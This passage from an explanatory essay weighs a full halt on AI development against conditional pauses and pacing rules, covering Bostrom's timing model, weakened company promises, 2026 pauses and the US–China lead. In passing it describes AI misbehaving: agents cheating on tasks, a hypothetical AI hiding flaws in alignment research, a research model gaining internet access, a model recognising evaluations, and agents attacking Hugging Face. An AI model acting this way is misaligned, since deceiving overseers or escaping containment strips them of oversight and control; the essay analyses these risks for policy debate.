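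These are good arguments against racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out to oppose, but they support slow development at least as well as a full stop. During a halt, researchers could study the present generation of models indefinitely but not the next one, and they would probably learn less each year. Someone who accepted the arguments could prefer a series of stops, with a small step forward after each. MIRI objects to that plan because nobody knows which step would be fatal.

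### The danger of a sudden restart

Belrose's other main worry is the overhang that could build up during a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued while training stopped, developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If a government then lifted the pause all at once, they could use the extra computing power immediately. Belrose thinks that nearly all the risk of an AI catastrophe comes from sudden jumps of this kind, because people would have little time to notice and correct a fault.

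*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of slower AI development, cites an estimate that the computing power used for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, a sixteenfold jump is about two years' growth. Two years of progress arriving at once would be dangerous, but institutions might be able to prepare for it during a ten-year pause.

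Better algorithms could matter far more than better chips. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold each year, which would make each chip about 59,000 times as effective after ten years. Even a small part of that gain could let someone train a dangerous model in secret, so an overhang that large would be more likely to cause the halt to fail than to remain unused until the halt ended.

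To address this problem, PauseAI would also pause work on relevant chips and algorithms, though it admits that algorithms are harder to police. Its pause has no fixed end date and would end only once people knew how to make powerful AI safe. A sudden jump in capability would then be less alarming, provided that this knowledge covered the systems that came after the jump. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who has funded much AI safety research, also included hardware in the worldwide pause he would choose if everyone shared his views. He was less sure about a partial pause, and thought that even decades might not be enough to prepare.

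Governments could also spread out the restart. If they doubled the permitted size of training runs every six months, developers would need two years to reach runs sixteen times as large. Belrose doubts that governments would manage a restart this careful, and a halt that collapsed in a political crisis would end without a schedule. She has since said she would oppose even a successful worldwide pause, because the power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. Limits on hardware address her concern about overhang but make the risk of tyranny worse.

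### Letting AI do the research

Some developers hope that AI will supply the missing knowledge. In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and use it to align more powerful systems. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company never gave the team the promised fifth of its computing power. Google DeepMind also expects future AI to help people oversee more capable AI. If this approach works, a long halt would be unnecessary. Developers could continue until they had AI capable of doing the research, pause briefly while thousands of copies worked on alignment, and then resume development.

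Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan to have AI solve the alignment problem in their book, in a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". The online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 11*, lists "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" among the questions that the chapter answers. MIRI argues that an AI system weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve a problem that has defeated human researchers for more than twenty years. It also argues that nobody may be able to trust a system capable of solving it, since developers would need its help because they did not yet know how to align it.

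Checking the work would not easily fix the second problem. People cannot fully test a method for aligning superintelligence until a superintelligence exists, whereas anyone can test a chess program by playing against it. A dishonest AI doing the research could hide a flaw in its proposal. Even an AI that wasn't trying to deceive anyone might have learned to produce whatever its reviewers found convincing, and agents that cheat on coding tasks could cheat on alignment research too.

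By 2026 AI was doing enough research to test the first objection a little. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, estimated that in October the agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

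When AI agents' success rate doubles in seven months, it is risky to assume that they will stay too weak to help with the research. But high scores on short tasks do not show that agents could find out how to align a superintelligence. A person can usually check a few hours' work on a program or a training run fairly quickly, whereas alignment research could take years of work with no agreed test of success.

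Automation also speeds up the research that creates the danger. If AI made alignment research and capability research three times as fast, researchers would learn three times as much each year but have a third as many years. Alignment would gain only if developers gave it a larger share of the effort. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory working at full speed devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and half to making AI more capable. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has seen research being automated at his own company, still called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

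A halt could give safety research an advantage from AI assistants that it does not have during a race. Alignment researchers would keep the agents of 2026, which are far more useful than what a halt in 2023 would have left them, while a ban would stop others from using the same agents for capability research. This advantage would depend on enforcing the ban, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be difficult.

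Researchers could also use agents they do not trust, by isolating them, monitoring them and checking their results. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, most people who work on such methods expect them to fail above some level of AI capability. MIRI and supporters of automated research disagree mainly about whether AI can solve alignment before reaching that level, and no one has evidence that settles the question.

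### Making people more intelligent first

Soares and Yudkowsky would use a long halt to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the enhanced people. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they have suggested a team of genetically engineered geniuses. Another possible route is uploading, which means copying a person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks as the person did.

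Enhancing human intelligence is attractive because a smarter person would still start with human feelings and loyalties, which nobody knows how to give a machine. PauseAI mentions enhancement as a fallback if alignment research stalls during a pause.

Many people who agree with MIRI about the danger think enhancing human intelligence would take far too long. A child conceived with the help of new genetic methods would need at least twenty years to become a researcher, and breeding for intelligence over several generations could take a century or more. Uploading a human mind is further from present science. Belrose pointed out in 2023 that scientists had only recently mapped the connections in a fruit fly's brain, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Soares thinks humanity probably has less than ten years, so enhancement could not arrive in time unless a halt came first.

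Enhancing people might not be safe either. Even a kind person could make a fatal mistake after becoming vastly more capable than everyone else. Enhancing many people slowly, so that they could restrain each other, would reduce that danger but take longer.

### How long would be worth waiting?

Carlsmith discusses Bostrom's paper when weighing the costs of delay. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting may give the surgeon time to improve, but the patient may die first.

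His basic model counts only the expected years of life of people alive now. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing, and people face only the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the only choice is between building superintelligence immediately and never building it, building it immediately gives people more years on average unless the risk of extinction exceeds 97%.

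The model becomes more informative when safety research can lower the risk. Let *p* be the risk if someone launches superintelligence today, and *s* the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly risk of death is 1/40, or 0.025, before a launch and 1/1,400, or about 0.0007, after a successful one. The best time to wait, in years, is then:

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p* × (0.025 + *s*) / (0.025 − 0.0007)]

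If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, *s* is −ln(0.9), about 0.105, and the best delay is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%, and 21% of the people alive at the start have died of other causes. The average person can expect about 910 more years of life, compared with 700 if the launch happens today. Waiting 20 years would reduce the risk to 6%, but the average would fall to about 813 years because so many people would die before the launch.

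The best delay depends on both the starting risk and the speed of research, as these results from Bostrom's paper show:

| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
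| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A long delay is unnecessary if research is very fast, and often pointless if it is very slow. The wait is longest when the initial risk is very high and research lowers it slowly. That is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, so if they are right, even a model that ignores future generations can support a halt lasting decades. If research would stall, as Belrose believes, the rows near the top of the table apply, and someone who put the risk at 50% would launch immediately.

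The model will strike many readers as reckless. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, people facing a 99% risk would wait 35.5 years and then launch at a risk of about 69%. This is because the model counts a 1,400-year life as 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one and gives no weight to people not yet born, whom Bostrom left for later work. He also tested other assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay in the worked example grows to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay shrinks to 6.7 years.

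The death rate matters more. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but Carlsmith's figure for actual deaths is about 0.75% a year, because most people alive now are fairly young. With the lower rate, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about 20 years in the example. But the lower rate understates future deaths, since death rates rise as people age, so a more realistic answer is between 9 and 20 years.

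The basic model also assumes steady progress, which doesn't match either side's position. Human enhancement would produce little progress on safety for decades and then, if it worked, a great deal. Suppose the risk stays at 50% for 20 years while enhanced researchers grow up, and then halves every year. By Bostrom's method, waiting about 24 years would give the average person roughly 760 years of life, slightly more than the 700 from launching today. If the researchers needed 30 years to get started, launching today would be better. At an initial risk of 99%, waiting would be much better whether they needed 20 years or 30.

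Bostrom, like Belrose, thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have the real system to study, and he predicts a "safety windfall" in the first weeks or months after AGI exists. He would therefore move quickly until then and pause for a few months or years before deploying the system widely. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this accelerationism and, in *Full speed ahead*, calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy. His preferred timing would require people to keep a possibly misaligned AGI under control while they study it, and MIRI does not think anyone knows how to do that.

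All these answers depend on how fast safety research would reduce the risk, which Gan points out nobody has measured. Amodei argues that today's models make such research much more productive than it was a few years ago, but this doesn't give a regulator a number to use. Gan calculates how productive the research would have to be. In his scenario, a regulator caps the risk of catastrophe at roughly 1% a month and lets development fall at most a year behind schedule, for fear that a rival will catch up. Without safety research, the final AI system would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. If each halving took 2.9 months of a laboratory's entire computing power, they would need at least 17 of the 30 months available. If research were half as productive, they would need about 34 months, and the regulator could not meet both limits.

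Gan proposes that the laboratory pause development, put all its computing power into safety, and then resume at the original pace. Its computing power would keep growing during the pause. After a year, the laboratory could keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research. The growth that Belrose fears as an overhang would then support that research, as long as nobody used it to develop AI faster.

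Based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the risk of catastrophe would be 8% even if research were only just productive enough for the plan to work, compared with 75% at full speed. Both figures also depend on the assumption that what researchers learn from today's models will protect people from stronger ones. Belrose doubts that researchers can learn enough without access to the stronger models. MIRI expects the hardest problems to appear only in those models, when a mistake could be fatal.

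## Why do others who admit the gap prefer conditional pauses and enforced rules?

Many people who accept that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe prefer a conditional pause, in which developers keep building and stop only when a model becomes too capable for the available safeguards. This is one answer if researchers learn most from new models but those models may be dangerous. Some supporters think development will produce the missing knowledge, others think governments would never agree to a halt, and many think both.

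### Two statements from 2023

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) described three possible worlds. In the optimistic one, existing methods would be largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, alignment would take a great deal of work but be achievable. In the pessimistic one, advanced AI could not be made safe and so must not be built. Anthropic did not claim to know which world we live in, but said that if the evidence pointed to the pessimistic one, it would sound the alarm and help the world prevent dangerous AI.

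Anthropic therefore agreed with MIRI that people would have to stop developing AI if it could not be made safe. But MIRI would stop until somebody finds a method, whereas Anthropic would continue until the evidence showed that there was none. That evidence might come late, since Anthropic conceded in the same document that the pessimistic world could look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed.

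Holden Karnofsky was closer to MIRI in *We're Not Ready*, his essay of the same year. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if development stayed roughly on course, and he would have paused at once if everyone had shared his views. Ideally, he would have ended the pause when people knew how to go a little further at negligible risk, then paused again before the risk grew. Yet he had spent months helping companies adopt responsible scaling policies, an early form of conditional pause.

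A company with such a policy first lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. It decides in advance which safeguards each ability would require, and tests its models for those abilities during development. If an ability appears before its safeguards are ready, the company stops training or holds the model back until they are.

Karnofsky's reasons for supporting these policies were mostly political. Some people thought the danger was far off, some expected safety research to keep up, and some cared most about staying ahead of other countries. Few would accept a pause now, but all could accept one that began only if a dangerous ability appeared. He also worried that a campaign for a full pause might win only a partial one. One country might stop while researchers moved to another, or a law might limit large training runs but not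 better algorithms. If such a pause collapsed, AI could advance faster than before, and the public might decide that its advocates had raised a false alarm.

He thought an American moratorium on training runs beyond the current frontier would probably do good, even with weak enforcement and no foreign partners, if lawmakers meant it to last until scientists could convincingly limit the risk. But he thought a badly enforced executive order that the next president would probably cancel would be worse than nothing. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill falls between the two, because Congress would enact it but a new department could end it without any scientific progress.

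Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. That is a reason to be careful with his case for letting companies continue, though his preference for a worldwide pause went against that interest. He also wrote that company policies would not be enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter.

### What became of the promises

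In a policy published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures. The "and/or" could let the company keep training a model while delaying its release.

In 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. According to *Do not accept*, a campaign website, the company's reason was that pausing made no sense if its rivals kept racing ahead. The site also cites the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index, which found that four companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the old and new versions of the companies' published policies.

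Anthropic's reason has some force. If one of several equally capable developers stops, the others will probably build the dangerous system anyway, and the one that cared enough to stop will lose its influence over how they do it. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023. A promise that holds only if competitors slow down gives the public little protection during a race, when the public needs it most. The removal is good evidence that voluntary promises are too weak, but that supports a law binding every company as much as it supports a halt.

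OpenAI and Meta had left themselves similar leeway in 2025. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* required strong safeguards before the release of models with "high" capability, and also during the development of models with "critical" capability. But OpenAI said it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. Meta could argue that its model was no longer unique once a rival's product offered the same help. The catastrophes Meta listed involved cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control was not a separate category. Sanders quoted promises like these in his August letter, but their wording gave the companies several ways to say that the promises did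 not yet apply.

### The stops that did happen

Companies did stop some work in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported that month in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...". From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also began requiring safety cases, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

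In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

The GPT-6.1 decision is close to what supporters of conditional pauses hope for. Tests found a fault, and OpenAI gave up a valuable release even though no law required it to. Its next product, GPT-6.2 Astra, behaved better on many measures but also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, which makes its better results harder to interpret. The September pause ended once OpenAI had repaired its containment, which it could do without learning how to align the model inside. Both pauses also followed incidents, and a company can learn from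 an incident only if people survive it.

Anthropic's restraint has been milder. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. It is holding back the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on future ones.

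A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its models met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. The company had defined this danger sign in advance, and it responded with a delay and a two-week wait. Anthropic itself will judge its progress, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

### From testing to pacing

Supporters of enforcement asked for steadily more during 2026. In June, Anthropic supported having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. MIRI welcomed the coverage and urged its readers to ask politicians for an international halt. ControlAI staff responded with a post titled "Anthropic did not call for a pause". They were right, because Anthropic wanted the option to exist but did not ask anyone to use it. Still, the option resembles MIRI's off switch,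 so the two sides could work together to build it.

Amodei's proposal for testing modelled on aviation followed the same month. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's accompanying framework, which would require companies to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would keep companies from choosing a lenient evaluator.

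In the June essay, Amodei explained that he had not asked for such rules earlier because nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so lawmakers might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He still wanted rules for the dangers now emerging, with preparations to tighten them quickly, but thought governments should not act too early. MIRI, by contrast, concludes from the same uncertainty that development should stop well before the danger takes shape.

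In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A more urgent September letter, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), called on the laboratories to negotiate a common pacing framework at once, with outsiders checking compliance, while governments worked on laws.

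In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow down. He argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a group just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman joined the call, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, and Elon Musk responded favourably.

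Amodei proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they could examine training as well as finished models.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

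Training would continue throughout. Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He came to support a slowdown because researchers could learn a great deal from newer models, and he thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

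This argument answers part of the case for a pause in 2023, but it also supports the case for a halt now, since researchers would still have today's models to study. Amodei's objections to a halt therefore depend more on his other reasons, particularly the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. A leading company can gain from rules that hold back its rivals. Anthropic's own six-week delay is some evidence of sincerity because, as Amodei noted, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

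### The November plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to pace the frontier. A model that helps build its successor can be dangerous long before customers see it, so the law would go further than the June plan. Companies would have to assess a model each time they started training it or using it internally, and the government could block either step as well as a public release.

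Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Without such a rule, a company could immediately put each new model to work on the next, and progress could become too fast for people to follow. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days for itself, and cites pressure from investors. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

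States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that followed the federal rules could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. He disagrees with the plan's underlying belief that companies can make the risks acceptable through careful work and moderate caution, which he calls the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so it would not help much if every other company met them.

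### Auditors before standards

The White House has already set deadlines for some of these ideas. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters's December 2026 report "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

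The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. Auditors can still help close the adoption gap by checking whether companies follow their own rules, and they might have noticed the badly configured tests behind several of the year's break-ins. But they cannot certify that a future system will be safe if the science needed to judge it does not exist. The Accord is also voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would be breaking a promise but would not be acting illegally.

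The same difficulty affects stricter plans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a framework OpenAI proposed in June specified the limits on state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the danger thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Most of what the system would need to work did not yet exist, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

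### When nobody can read the signs

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says safe development depends on three things: progress in safety research, the ability to judge how dangerous a system is, and the ability to hold back. A permanent ban needs only the last of these, while a conditional pause also needs people who can judge danger well enough to know when to stop.

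The invented figures used earlier to compare a halt with enforcement show how much depends on that judgement. Full compliance left a risk of either 25% or 3%, with equal chances, so enforcement alone left an average risk of 14%. A halt left 10%. If a warning sign reliably appeared in the bad case and never in the good one, developers would stop only when they needed to, and the average risk would be 6.5%, lower than under either alternative.

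Real warning signs may not appear, or people may misread them. If *q* is the chance that people recognise the bad case in time, the average risk in percentage points is:

14 − 7.5*q*

The conditional pause is safer than an immediate halt only if *q* is above about 53%. If a late halt is harder and leaves a 15% risk, *q* has to be above 80%. The benefits of AI favour the conditional pause, because people give them up only if the sign appears. If losing those benefits is as bad as a five-percentage-point increase in risk, the conditional pause beats the immediate halt in this example even with poor signs.

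Halt advocates think that *q* is low and that a late stop would go badly. Westover (2026) makes the fullest version of this argument in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project. Westover considers a rule under which a company must halt development unless it can convince auditors that its model is safe. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements about complicated documents, under heavy pressure to let a profitable industry continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, and the companies would then continue with official approval.

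Under PauseAI's licensing plan, the same ignorance would lead to a halt. The plan differs in what regulators do when the evidence is unclear. A law could tell them to refuse licenses in that case, but Westover doubts that they would keep refusing in practice. The 2026 disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about whether newer models had really improved suggests that the evidence might often be unclear.

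Westover also imagines a magic box that correctly predicts whether releasing a model would cause direct harm, and argues that waiting for its warning would still be a mistake. Thieves could steal the methods behind a nearly dangerous model and finish the work elsewhere. Diplomats might have too little time to negotiate after the warning, and other countries would find it hard to believe a promise to stop later. Companies would have a reason to avoid tests that might produce embarrassing results. Westover admits that a conditional pause could also last too long, letting an adversary build powerful AI first.

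ControlAI objects to the race itself. In *The Three Filters*, Amadori argues in a personal capacity that almost every plan for superintelligence ends in war, extinction or permanent dictatorship. Amadori also objected that the plan in Amodei's June essay restricted the release of powerful AI, when governments need to restrict its development worldwide. If a group of democracies tried to build superintelligence first, it would still have to cut corners to win, and the losing side would have a reason to attack before it was too late. One participant in the forum discussion of *The Three Filters* said that a winner could escape extinction only if alignment were easy enough to achieve during a race.

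Amodei's November plan partly answers this objection because it would let governments block training, but it would not end the race between countries. He relies on America's lead being long enough to allow reasonable precautions, which is plausible for a delay of months but much less so for a delay of many years.

### Rules that need no warning sign

Supporters of partial measures can answer that some of these measures work even if nobody can tell whether a model is safe, because inspectors can enforce them without judging the model's character. To enforce a 90-day wait, an inspector needs to know when a company finished a model and what it used the model for, and to enforce a cap on computing power, how the company used its chips.

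Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would start by making companies disclose how they divide their computing power and having independent auditors verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research to make AI more capable and 4% for other research, including safety. Governments would then make companies move computing power from capability research to serving customers and to safety. This would cost the companies less than a halt, since they could keep selling their products.

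The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time some of these measures would gain. The figures for the waits and for Anthropic's delay come from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days before dangerous abilities arrive |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
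| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |
| 15% cap on capability research | About a year before an explosive rise in AI ability |

These are uncertain forecasts from a model of AI progress, and they assume that developers apply each wait throughout the period. Lifland thinks the estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low. But the estimates suggest that a wait delays the first milestone by roughly the length of the wait and the second by up to about twice that, probably because researchers can continue with an older model during the wait. Postponing one training run delays progress much less, because the rest of the research goes on.

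Partial measures could also produce evidence for a later decision about a halt. Embedded evaluators could see whether a company's safety methods work during training, and disclosures would show whether the company spends more on safety as its models become more capable. A government that has enforced a short wait will know more about how to enforce a long one. If these measures showed that companies could not control their models even while following every rule, the case for a halt would be much stronger.

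Many halt advocates accept some of this. Lifland supports the risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and power to block models, but also argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If negotiations failed, Lifland would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. Westover proposes a six-month wait as a stopgap. Lifland and colleagues add that American rules would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable models to copy and fewer new methods to steal.

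Even partial measures may not be politically achievable. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a pause a blunder because development would resume later from a worse position, and prefers adjusting the speed of AI progress to what institutions can handle. But Leicht says nobody has defined what that means in practice, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if no good one is ready. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to the December 2026 Axios report "AI leaders beg".

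Another danger is that weak rules will satisfy people who would otherwise demand strong ones. Karnofsky saw this risk in 2023 but thought it low. He expected company policies to serve as a minimum if the public wanted strict regulation, and he thought it wrong to oppose an improvement because others might mistake it for a solution. The companies have since weakened several of those policies, so the minimum was less secure than he hoped. A law would be harder to abandon than a company's promise, though Congress could weaken it too.

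How much the delays reduce risk depends on how quickly researchers learn. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a one-year delay lowers a 25% risk to 22.5%, and if they remove half, it lowers the risk to 12.5%. Amodei expects a year or two of extra work on alignment to make a large difference. Lifland thinks that people are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, and that making the risk very small would take many years. Larsen and Dean don't expect the year gained from their plan to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

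## Could a halt be agreed and kept?

Even if no one knows how to make superintelligence safe, the right response depends on whether governments can agree to stop building it and enforce that agreement. If a halt would soon collapse, the best course might be to apply every known safeguard, however weak, and do as much safety research as the race allows.

The invented figures used earlier show how reliable a halt would have to be. Under enforcement, the average risk of catastrophe was 14%, and a halt that broke down led to catastrophe 30% of the time. A halt is therefore safer than enforcement only if its chance of breaking down is below about 47%. Someone certain of the bad case, in which full compliance leaves a 25% risk, could accept a chance of up to about 83%. The less people trust the known safeguards, the less reliable a halt they should be willing to try. But a halt that broke down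 might start a worse race than the one before it. If catastrophe then followed 40% of the time, the two limits would fall to 35% and about 63%.

### How long an American pause might last

Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months. They thought a pause by both the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

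Most newer estimates put the American lead over China at six to eight months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a gap of four to 14 months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, an American government testing centre, examined the Chinese model in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In October, Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) also reports his estimate that China makes only 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%.

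Some evidence suggests a smaller gap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent Chinese models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, analysts thought it could cut the American lead to weeks. But the government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

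China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap between US and Chinese AI models at about 3%, the smallest on record. That percentage is a poor measure of how far behind China is in time, because models with very different abilities can get nearly equal scores on a test that has become easy for all of them.

None of these figures directly measures how long a pause would last. They compare released models, and companies have stronger unreleased ones. Chinese developers would also have fewer new American models to copy, as Lifland and colleagues pointed out. And catching up with a paused American company is not the same as building superintelligence, so after six months the United States might have lost its lead, but the world would not necessarily be in danger.

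Losing the lead could still make the world less safe. A country that is six months ahead can use those months for precautions when its systems become dangerous, but not if it has already lost its lead by pausing earlier. This is a good reason to oppose an early American pause that has little chance of becoming international. Scher replies that a race to stay ahead of China would give researchers only a couple of months for alignment. If alignment takes many years, an early pause would therefore reduce safety only a little, though the United States could still lose economic and military power.

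A halt would not need every country's consent. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could detect and deter development elsewhere. That is plausible for most countries, which cannot make such chips themselves, but much less so for China, so the United States and China would have to agree first.

### When stopping serves a country's own interest

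Critics of a halt often argue that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this argument with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

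In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a country more likely to get superintelligence first, but a racing country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of it. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses and still wins has no such risk. Each outcome then has a value for each country:

- Winning safely is worth 1.
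- Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- Loss of control costs both countries *C*, whichever of them caused it. *C* can be greater than 1, since extinction may be far worse than winning is good.

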